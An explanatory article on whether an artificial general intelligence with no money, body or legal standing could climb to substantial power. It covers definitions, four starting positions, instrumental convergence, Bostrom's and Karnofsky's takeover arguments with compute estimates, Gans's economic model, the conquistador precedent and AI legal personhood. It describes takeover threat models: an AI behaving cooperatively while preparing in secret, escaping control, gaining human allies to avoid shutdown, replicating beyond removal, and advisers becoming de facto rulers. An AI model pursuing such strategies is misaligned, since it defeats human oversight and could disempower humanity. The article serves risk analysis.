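# Could an artificial general intelligence gain real-world power from a powerless start?

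## The starting position and the meaning of power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do, at least as well as they do it. People have long debated whether such a system could gain substantial influence over the world if it began with almost none. It would start as software with no body, money or legal rights, and nobody would be obliged to do what it asked. People exert much of their influence through words, payments and instructions, and software can send all of these. Many still find it far-fetched that such a system could gain power, because people own the machines that AI runs on and can switch them off.

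*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between capability, autonomy and access, which the debate tends to merge. The definition of AGI specifies only capability. A system's autonomy (how freely it acts) and access (what it can reach) depend on its starting position.

### AGI and agents

Researchers and companies have not agreed on a definition of AGI. Many definitions come from the firms that build the models, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) warns that each firm's version gets mixed up with the features of its own product. By some accounts, a kind of AGI already exists. For example, the same paper cites Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, who compares the coding ability of its model Claude to that of the company's top engineers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency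 of a well-educated adult, and adapts psychological tests for humans to check ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception. Expert surveys often ask instead about systems that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive comes from these differences in definition.

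The exact threshold for AGI may matter less to questions about power than it seems. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, does not require AGI, only a system that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power when done very well, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, likewise argues that an AI with only the abilities needed to take over the world would deserve as much concern as one superior to people in every field. AGI remains a convenient reference point because a system at that level has few gaps in its abilities that could explain a failure to gain power. A system can still fully meet the definition of AGI without owning anything.

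An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, not only by answering questions. Developers turn language models into agents by embedding them in larger software. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding program carries it out and adjusts it as results come back.

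Carlsmith uses a wider notion, agentic planning, which means making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. A person arranging a trip does this, and so does the game-playing program AlphaGo, but a thermostat or a forest fire does not. A system that only answers questions can also qualify if it chooses its answers because they promote some objective, but not if it writes a good business plan merely because the prompt called for one. The planner need not be a single program. Carlsmith imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several modules, one proposing plans, another predicting their earnings, and a third judging whether they are legal and ethical. The combined system pursues the company's long-term earnings even though no individual module does.

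To pursue power, a system would need both the ability to plan and what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. This means understanding the world well enough to work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent its own shutdown. AlphaGo lacks this awareness because it models only the game of Go.

### Power

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* adopts Carlsmith's definition of power as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different goals. Money, computing power, useful technology and authority are all power in this sense.

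The definition describes what philosophers call power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise have done. A basketball coach has power-over when deciding how the players train and who fills which position, although an honourable coach holds it with the team's consent and uses it for their benefit. Bales illustrates power-to with a researcher who develops a cure for cancer. The resulting wealth widens what the researcher can do, and better health widens what the patients can do, so nobody has to lose for the researcher to gain. An AI could therefore gain a great deal of power-to without taking anything from anyone. But Tarsney adds that where agents want different things and will not give way, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, because each can secure its preferred outcome only if the others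 cannot prevent it.

The computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues gave power-to a mathematical form, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R is a reward function that scores states, and V* is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards by following the best possible plan. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the present state, and the fraction keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. A state therefore gives more power the better an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. Permanent shutdown scores poorly on this measure because no other state can follow it.

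Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict, for every pair, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal will want protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless will want to raise the odds of the few good ones, and these are different kinds of power. One position is clearly more powerful than another if it offers everything the other does and more. In other cases, which position is more powerful can depend on the AI's goals, and this limits any attempt to rank an AI's possible starting positions.

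### Four starting positions

An AI's starting position is the access, resources, permissions and human contacts it has before it gains any more. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, provides terms for describing it. A system's deployment context is its intended use and the environment in which it runs. Its affordances are the resources and opportunities through which it can affect the world, and its permissions are its authorisation to use them. Two copies of the same model can differ in all of these, so "powerless" can refer to quite different situations.

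| Starting position | What the AI lacks | What it still has |
|---|---|---|
| A system that only answers questions | A body, money, legal standing, allies, authority, and any way to act except through its answers | Knowledge, speed, many copies running at once, and a conversation with everyone who consults it |
| An agent with internet access but no authority | A body, money, legal standing, allies, authority, and accounts of its own | Knowledge, speed, whatever copies its operator runs, the use of open online services, and a way to contact strangers |
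| A deployed agent using its owner's accounts | A body, and any money, legal standing or authority in its own right | Knowledge, speed, copying within its owner's limits, the use of its owner's money and authority, the owner's contacts, and an owner who wants it to succeed |
| A copy running without an owner | A body, legal standing, authority, and a sponsor to pay its costs or vouch for it; usually money and allies too | Knowledge, speed, online contact with people, no owner's supervision, and further copies if it can obtain the hardware |

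Speed and copying are advantages that no human beginner has. Carlsmith, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, whereas modern computer chips run at around two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. These figures compare components, and an AI does not finish work ten million times sooner than a person. Copying is a more straightforward advantage, because people can duplicate a trained system far more easily than they can train a second human expert. In the first three rows of the table, however, the operator normally decides how many copies run.

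**A system that only answers questions** depends entirely on what people do with its answers, but it can still gain considerable power. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it. The AI is effectively in control, even though its permissions have not changed since it was installed.

An agent with internet access can browse, write and run code, and call on outside services. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for measuring independence, and such an agent corresponds to its lowest level. A human sponsor supplies its accounts and its compute, meaning the hardware and running time it needs. The sponsor can end its activity by stopping the program or revoking its credentials. The agent can write to strangers, but they have no particular reason to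 do what it asks.

**A deployed agent using its owner's accounts** belongs on the same rung, since a sponsor still supports it, but it has access to much more. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists what such an agent may be able to use: its owner's files, logged-in browser sessions, passwords and other credentials, cloud services, code repositories, and in some cases physical devices. A coding agent may edit files, run commands and trigger changes in a cloud system within a single job. Consumer agents with access to their users' accounts are already on the market. Such an agent owns nothing, and its owner can take back its access, but a bank or an employer that receives its instructions may see only the owner's name.

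**A copy running without an owner** no longer depends on one, but it has also lost the owner's support. Qu and colleagues call the developed form a self-sovereign agent, a persistent system that obtains and allocates the resources it needs to run without ongoing human involvement. They place three levels above the sponsored agent. An agent at the second level expects to earn at least what its operation costs, but it still depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has. At the third level, new copies appear faster than anyone can remove them, so the agent can survive the loss of any single copy. An agent at the fourth level also revises its own strategies and code as conditions change. Qu and colleagues regard this as a near-term possibility, but in April 2026 they found little evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions. An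 ownerless agent also has no identity as a natural person, which makes ordinary banking difficult.

Spore.fun, a small experiment launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and social-media accounts and produce successor agents. Some lines have survived under market pressure and others have died out. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) argues that when many parties each supply a part of this kind of infrastructure, none of them can stop the agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) is more sceptical. A wallet lets an agent pay for things without a person approving each payment, but it makes the agent no harder to shut down, since the operators of the models and servers it relies on can still withdraw them. The two papers disagree about who controls the machines, which does not depend on whether the agent owns a wallet.

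The four positions are not in order of increasing power. An agent that an owner trusts with a company's accounts may be able to do far more than a copy that has no owner but has to search for its next hour of compute.

### From local influence to human disempowerment

An AI's influence is local when it changes what happens in one firm, household or town and people can still put things right. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to town A while leaving town B without any. This harm is easier to contain because the system does not try to gain more power or resist its operators. At the other end of the scale, Carlsmith suggests counting power-seeking as high-impact when it causes more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.

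Sotala introduces the term *major strategic advantage* for technological and other advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where "catastrophic" means serious harm on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* refers to an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this is relative, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to withstand later attacks as well as present ones. Sotala's lower threshold matters because an AI might act before reaching the higher one. If it expected a rival system to move first, it could act early on poor odds rather than accept worse odds later, and do enormous damage even if it failed.

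*Human disempowerment* means humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It can happen without any one machine gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies, governments and individuals hand functions to many AI systems until those systems make all the decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment "permanent" only when humanity has also lost every realistic means of regaining its influence, which could happen while people remain alive and prosperous. Delegation alone does not make disempowerment permanent, because people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the system.

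The scale from Stix and colleagues would classify these cases differently because it grades losses of control by severity and persistence. *Deviation* causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, *bounded* loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and *strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They leave human disempowerment out of the scale because its nature is uncertain. An AI that quietly gathered money and authority without harming anyone would hardly register on the scale until late, although its power would have been growing throughout.

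Bales distinguishes three senses in which AI could disempower people:

- *Domination* is illegitimate power over people. On one philosophical view the mere ability to control them is enough, even if the AI never uses it, but Bales concentrates on cases where it does.
- *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life from day to day, by finding food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things that matter to them.
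- *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the course of civilisation, whether people would have exercised it through democratic consultation or through the whims of a single dictator.

An AI that grew rich and hired people on good terms could direct much of their labour and still leave them able to live well. A comfortable, well-fed population could still have no say in where its civilisation was heading. Human disempowerment as defined above corresponds to disenfranchisement, and Bales thinks its most radical forms would result only from extremely strong AI power.

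### Why an AI might seek power

The usual argument that agents would pursue power, and not just have a use for it, relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. For example, an agent can rarely finish a task after being shut down, and money or compute helps with most tasks. Carlsmith therefore expects that misaligned systems, those pursuing goals their developers did not intend, will by default seek power if they plan well enough to see its benefits. He points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The rewards depended only on seeing or staying hidden, yet the agents learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in their environment. The setting was very simple, and Carlsmith leaves open how much planning these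 agents did.

Thorstad objects that this treats several claims as one. Power may help with an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, and an agent may pursue some power without going to catastrophic lengths. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. He also doubts the theorems that Turner and colleagues derived from their definition of power, which imply that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. If a designer replaced the single shutdown state with a large enough network of harmless states that an agent could never leave, the same reasoning would imply that most agents prefer to enter that network.

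*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of tendencies that emerge as language models train, argues that critiques of this kind leave the safety concern standing but change what its proponents have to show by experiment. Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He argues that it predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may predict little in a world of many rivals where seeking power takes great effort and is risky. Carlsmith similarly observes that few people try to found a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. On both accounts, the incentive to seek power depends on how difficult and risky it is to gain, and an AI that starts with nothing would find it hard. Doubts about the thesis are therefore strongest when an AI has little power, and weaken as its position improves.

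These arguments do not establish that a future AGI will seek power. From here on, the question is how far an AI in one of the four starting positions could get if it did seek power, and by which pathways. A pathway is a general type of route from a starting position to substantial influence.

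## The argument that intelligence can be turned into power

An AGI that owned nothing could still do cognitive work, which people already pay for. The general argument that it could rise from there has four premises:

1. People who hold power will exchange some of it for cognitive work.
2. An AGI can supply that work.
3. An AGI can use each gain to obtain the next.
4. Nothing stops this process before the AGI's influence is substantial.

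The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold for the same system over the same period. An AI might do valuable work for years without keeping anything it could build on, or it might build steadily until somebody noticed and switched it off. The second possibility concerns premise 4, which belongs with the discussion of opposition. José Luis Ricón observes in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* that AI-safety researchers have written a great deal about whether AGI is possible and whether it would have the goals its makers intended, but rather little about why it would win a contest with humanity, which many simply assert.

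### What cognitive work can buy

People pay for machine cognition. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on a personal website, puts the combined revenue of the major AI providers at about $90 billion a year. But this money goes to the companies, not the models. A model that does good work mostly gains access. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that operators may widen a system's role over time, so the restrictions at deployment are weak evidence of later ones. The AI would gain power only if it used some of this access for its own purposes or earned money for itself.

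Supply and demand make it harder to turn intelligence into power. An expert can charge a lot because few others can do the same work. If anyone can rent the same model, competition pushes the price of its work down towards the cost of running it, and the buyers keep most of the benefit. An AI could escape this by doing something nobody else can do, or by doing ordinary work in enormous volume. The two main versions of the argument correspond roughly to these two options.

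Some kinds of power also cannot be gained through trade. A court or an army does not hand over its authority in return for good analysis. But Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish formal authority from practical influence, and an AI that never receives the right to decide may still sway the person who has it.

Premise 2 looks almost true by definition, at least for work that a person could do remotely. But what an AGI can achieve also depends on its surroundings. Ricón imagines sending an AGI running in a small data centre to the middle of the Amazonian jungle, where it could do nothing of interest, or to seventeenth-century London, where it could do little more. An AGI has prospects today because strangers can rent computing power fairly anonymously and because people conduct so many of their relationships through screens. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that "general intelligence" has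 no clear meaning, because what counts as intelligent depends on the goal and the environment. Ricón replies that the argument requires only a system that does better than groups of people at many goals in one environment, the Earth in this century.

### The version from superior ability

The older version of the argument, which Bostrom developed in *Superintelligence* (2014), relies on an AI far more able than any person. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the six abilities he considers most important for an AI trying to take control: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing economic value. He calls these superpowers, and an AI has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. It would not need all six at the start,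 because an AI with enough skill at AI research could develop the others.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a system that becomes more and more useful in improving itself. Second, the system comes to do most of this work, and its abilities increase very quickly. Third, it prepares in secret, making a long-term plan, behaving cooperatively and escaping human control if it has to. Fourth, it acts openly once opposition can no longer stop it. The AI gains ability before resources, and its developers provide the hardware for its early growth.

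Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that a sufficiently capable AI would need very little to start with. In a scenario that Ricón quotes, an AI with internet access designs a radically new technology, and people who do not know whom they are working for carry out the physical steps. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* describes a takeover by an artificial superintelligence (ASI) in more general terms. The AI avoids causing alarm until it is confident of success, and meanwhile improves its software and acquires more hardware.

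The main evidence for this version is an analogy with human evolution. People dominate other animals, and Bostrom attributes this to a slightly expanded set of mental abilities. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading guide quotes, objects that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no such power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis suggests it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

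Participants in the reading group add that humans 20,000 years ago had roughly the same brains as people today but few of their capabilities, and that most of the later growth came from language, writing and accumulated knowledge. This weakens the idea that raw intelligence produces power. The objection applies less to an AI that has learned from much of humanity's written record, since it would not have to accumulate that knowledge again. It would still lack whatever people have never written down, and the institutions that put knowledge to use.

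Ricón tries to make the argument without its more speculative elements, ruling out advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement and any skill at manipulation beyond that of the best human con artist. That leaves only speed, memory and planning. He then pictures a company like Google whose employees share thoughts directly, remember as much as they like and think a hundred times faster than normal. Much of what slows a real company, such as meetings, layers of management and staff turnover, would disappear. He believes this organisation could threaten humanity given enough time. Because the thought experiment starts with a whole company's resources, it bears more on premise 3 than on how an AI could begin from nothing.

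Ricón also doubts that intelligence helps much where events are noisy. Nobody can predict a fair coin, and he does not believe that any AI could work out which small actions would set off a civil war in a distant country. A modest advantage can still be enough to win a contest. He cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who notes that an investor who earns an extra one per cent a year can make a billionaire's fortune, and that slightly better moves in a board game add up to almost certain victory. But such an advantage accumulates only if the AI can keep acting, and one that depends on its operator's permission may not get many chances.

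### The version from numbers

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a version of the argument that does not require AI to be more capable than humans. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he supposes that the first human-level system can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and estimates how many copies could run. Training a system takes far more computation than running it, so the hardware used to train one AI could then run a great many copies.

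He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That much running time would keep about 300 million copies going for a year each. Karnofsky points out that this is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google and more than a hundred times the size of the United States armed forces. It is also between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about five billion. He regards 300 million as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research that would let more of them run on the same machines.

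Karnofsky argues that AIs' lack of bodies should not reassure anyone. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would worry about them. The comparison leaves out an important difference. Those people would survive on their own planet if Earth cut the connection, whereas the AI copies would be running on machines that humans own. Karnofsky accepts that this makes things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find some way of becoming safe from shutdown, for example through human allies who rent servers for it.

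He also asks readers to suppose that the AIs coordinate with one another against humanity, and leaves the question of why they would do so for other essays. A great deal depends on this assumption, because 300 million copies working for different customers under different instructions would be an industry. They would have the combined strength of a single actor only if they shared an aim and could act on it together.

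Karnofsky thinks restricting the number of copies would create its own problem. If people ran only a few human-level systems, most of the world's computing power would be used for other things, and a single AI that obtained some of it could multiply with little competition. He compares this to dry tinder everywhere waiting for a spark, an image he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman.

### Karnofsky's figures in 2026

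Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and adjusted them for an early arrival, around 2036. He assumes that running each AI takes a tenth of the computation in her central estimate, and that training takes about ten times the computation she expected to be available by that year. Changing only the running figure back to her central estimate would cut the AI population to about 30 million. He notes that using all her central assumptions would raise it, because they imply a later and much larger training run.

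The training figure of 10³⁰ operations still looks very large. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so about 32 million of them would need a year at that speed to complete the training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and the world's at about 20 million. OpenAI's entire stock would need almost nineteen years. If 10²⁷ operations were enough to train a human-level system, Karnofsky's calculation would give only about 300,000 copies for a year.

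But a developer can run copies on more hardware than one training run occupied. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* roughly guesses that AI companies spend 60 per cent of their compute on serving customers, 30 per cent on training the next model and 10 per cent on experiments. The total stock of chips is therefore a better guide to how many copies could run than any single training run, and the amount of compute each copy needs matters a great deal. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates from market prices that about half an hour on an H100 does the work of one expert hour, on tasks that models can already handle. Karnofsky assumes ten copies to a chip, which is five times more favourable.

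| Hardware, all of it running AI workers | Copies at Karnofsky's running cost | Copies at Milkweed's running cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity (1.7 million H100 equivalents) | 17 million | 3.4 million |
| World capacity (about 20 million) | 200 million | 40 million |
| Enough for 10³⁰ operations in a year (32 million) | about 320 million | about 63 million |

These are upper limits, since no chip runs at its peak all the time and much of the world's hardware has other uses. But they understate the labour in one respect, because a chip can work all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40. Each copy is therefore worth roughly four employees.

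Estimates based on text processed or money spent are lower. In an article for Epoch AI, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) compared the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) handled by AI with the number a person reads, thinks and writes in a day. They calculated a figure of 7 million digital workers and described OpenAI's capacity as tens of millions, on the narrow range of tasks that AI could then do. That range has since widened. 01.me estimated that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026.

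Forecasts rise steeply from there. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies on 6 per cent of its compute, each thinking fifty times as fast as a person. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. If the company used all its compute this way, the equivalent would be more than 800 million people, well above Karnofsky's number. The forecast depends on large gains in software efficiency. For the hardware of 2026, Karnofsky's population is too high by a factor of between 1.5 and about 90, depending on the running cost and on whether one company or the whole world supplies the chips. *Counting AGIs* treats the size of this first population as one of the main things that will determine how far AGI transforms society.

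### Whether each gain leads to the next

Both versions need premise 3, that gains build on one another. *Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's account, in which a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, and success would attract further investment. Beyond a certain point the AI would do most of the work of improving itself, and every improvement would make it better at the next one. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* estimates that once AI reaches human ability, the effect would be like having a population of researchers that grows 25-fold every year.

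Critics of takeover scenarios doubt that adding more thinkers produces proportionate progress. The number of academic papers published each year has risen more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but neither science nor the economy has obviously sped up by a similar amount. Several researchers often make the same discovery independently, which suggests that a shortage of clever people was not what had delayed it. Research is also limited by the availability of good data, suitable instruments and the right earlier ideas. The game-playing program AlphaZero could master Go within about a day by playing against itself because Go has fixed rules and every piece is visible, but scientists cannot learn how a cell behaves through self-play.

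Building also takes time and money. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took around ten to build and fit out. A semiconductor factory costs billions of dollars. An AI that wanted new machinery would need materials, precision manufacturing and repeated testing, and it would have trouble hiding all of this.

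Even purely digital research has limits of this kind. Inference Magazine points out that copies of an AI researcher compete for compute with their own experiments. If their ideas were no better than the best human researchers', a company would do better to run no copies and use the compute for experiments.

Defenders of the argument reply that people build things slowly partly because they are still learning how, and that a second attempt usually takes much less time. A better reasoner could choose more informative experiments and so need fewer. It would also have many technologies to choose from, and might need only one that it could develop mainly by thinking. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, shows that computation can sometimes replace laborious measurement, although it learned from structures that people had spent decades measuring. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that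 physical research will have advanced less than digital work by 2030, and that this gap will give people strong incentives to remove the bottlenecks in physical research.

The objection is strongest against scenarios in which an AI invents a decisive weapon within weeks, and much weaker against an AI that accumulates money, customers and permissions inside the existing economy, since none of these requires a new factory. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for a gradual rise than for a sudden one, but a gradual rise also gives people more time to react.

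Sienicki and Sienicki express the general point in a formula:

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

The paper treats effective power (P) as a function F of cognitive capabilities (c), autonomy (a), access to resources (r), delegated authority (d), coordination with other systems and people (k), and the surrounding institutions and safeguards (η). It leaves F unspecified and warns that raising one factor need not raise P. For example, more money may not help with a particular task, and a better tool may help the people who supervise the system. For the argument to work, an increase in one factor must increase the others, because an AI that improved only c would be cleverer but no more influential.

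### Ability compared with whom?

An AI has a superpower in Bostrom's sense only if it outperforms the rest of civilisation. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to treating extraordinary capabilities as superpowers in this sense. A system could design software better than any human team and still be unable to prevail over opponents, because they might have comparable systems. An AI that can find weaknesses in computer networks is much less dangerous if the defenders have used a similar AI to fix the weaknesses in theirs.

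The objection reflects a different picture of how AI develops. Drexler expects a range of AI services that each do particular jobs for people, so that high capability is widely distributed, whereas many writers imagine an advanced system as a single rational agent with its own goals. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his picture fitted language models quite well, although they had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

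Karnofsky responds to the idea of a balance of power by arguing that distribution helps only if the other systems are on humanity's side. If AIs have goals that conflict with people's and are willing to cooperate with one another, the outcome depends on the strength of all the AIs against that of all the humans. He and Drexler disagree mainly about whether separate systems would cooperate in this way, and counting copies cannot settle that question. Drexler's distinction matters most for premise 1, because a powerful person has no need to make concessions to any one system when many offer similar abilities.

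### Gans's model of a climb from zero

The economist Joshua Gans has modelled an AI that literally starts with no power. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with what economists call a jungle economy, in which the strong take from the weak and nobody has to trade. Each person has a strength s between 0 and 1 and holds resources f(s). An agent can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI has a single goal, making paperclips, and begins with no resources and a strength of zero. Raising its strength to y costs c(y), and each further increase costs at least as much as the one before. The AI therefore chooses y to maximise the value of what it has left:

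π( ∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y) )

The integral adds up the resources of everyone weaker than y, and π converts resources into paperclips. If the next stronger person always holds more resources than the AI uses to overtake them, the AI eventually overtakes everyone and takes all their resources.

Suppose that everyone holds the same amount of resources and that the total is 1. If the cost of gaining strength is y²/4, even the last step costs only half of what it gains, so the AI becomes strong enough to take everything, spends a quarter of the world's resources doing so, and keeps the rest. If the cost is y² instead, the AI stops halfway because any further step would cost more than it gained, and the stronger half of the population keeps its property.

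The AI must also have enough resources for each step when it reaches it. Gans writes this condition as ∫₀ʸ f(s) ds > c(y + dy), which means that what the AI has taken from weaker people must exceed what it needs to become strong enough to challenge slightly stronger ones. It cannot begin with a government or a large company, however much it would gain by defeating one. Because it starts with nothing, it cannot begin at all unless it can win over the weakest target without using any resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually explain this first step by supposing that the AI persuades people or trades services with them, which is premise 1 again.

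Gans nevertheless concludes that the AI might restrain itself. He also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires creating one that specialises in power. The paperclip AI then faces the same problem that people face with AI, because the new system would be stronger than it is, would want resources for its own purposes and would take the paperclip AI's resources too. The paperclip AI would end up making no paperclips, so it never switches the new system on. It will still create research AIs, because they do not accumulate power and it can withhold resources from them. In that world AIs obtain resources only through voluntary trade, so Gans infers that people cannot be worse off.

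Gans presents the result as a set of conditions and mentions two ways it could fail. An AI might be better than people at giving another AI the right goals, or it might improve itself without creating a separate agent. He says that his paper cannot settle the second possibility. The numbers version suggests a third way, since an AI that runs more copies of itself gains capacity without designing a successor with different goals, as long as the copies keep the original aim. His final inference is also narrower than it looks, because an AI that never took anything by force could still become very rich through trade, the kind of exchange premise 1 describes.

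The model leaves out alliances, though real contests for power often depend on them. In the model, weak people cannot band together against the AI, and the AI cannot recruit some of them against the others.

### The conquistadors as a precedent

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo looked for cases in which a small group quickly gained great power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace and for a time ruled the capital through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and absorbed the survivors. By the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, many from peoples that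 resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and also captured the emperor. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European troops.

Kokotajlo gives much of the credit for these victories to strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had practised in earlier conquests. He does not think technology alone explains the victories, since some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than Afonso did. The Europeans succeeded even though they fought among themselves and knew little about the places they invaded. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might not need an overwhelming advantage either. Its takeover could look like a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that gradually become its real rulers.

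Matthew Barnett, replying to the essay, argued that disease was the main cause of the European conquests in the Americas. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war, and within a few years it had killed between 60 and 90 per cent of the population. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even a tenth of the Inca population vastly outnumbered Pizarro's men. Barnett thought this missed the point, because a society that has lost its leaders and most of its people does not function like a smaller version of itself. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew the limitation after reading three long histories. He said in a talk, *Lessons on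 AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

His cases count against the assumption that a group must be stronger than everyone else combined before it can take over. They are weaker evidence that a takeover can begin from a powerless start. Cortés had armed men, horses and cannons from the first day, and he could seize a ruler in person. Spain and Portugal also sent reinforcements, though far fewer than a full war effort would have involved. An AI would have none of these advantages at first, and people could cut off its electricity, but it would know far more about the society it was dealing with than Cortés did.

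Kokotajlo adds that claiming to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. Cortés used this claim even though his expedition was illegal. Some AIs would have a similar advantage, since a deployed agent using its owner's accounts would speak for someone whom other people already take seriously.

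## Money, computing power and legal standing

An AI that acts through its owner's accounts can move a lot of money without owning any of it, but the owner can close the accounts at any time. To hold resources of its own, it would need an income that covers its costs, machines to run on, and a person or legal entity to hold property and sign contracts for it. Each of these is hard to get without the others, because server rental companies expect payment, banks must identify their customers, and clients want someone they can sue if the work is bad.

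### Legal standing

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Companies are legal persons even though they have no bodies or minds, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the Whanganui River the same status. The definition doesn't exclude software, but no country has made AI systems legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not propose it.

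An AI can still take part in making a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person has looked at the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs, so any profit belongs to them. An AI that made a valuable discovery could not hold the patent either, because an American appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor.

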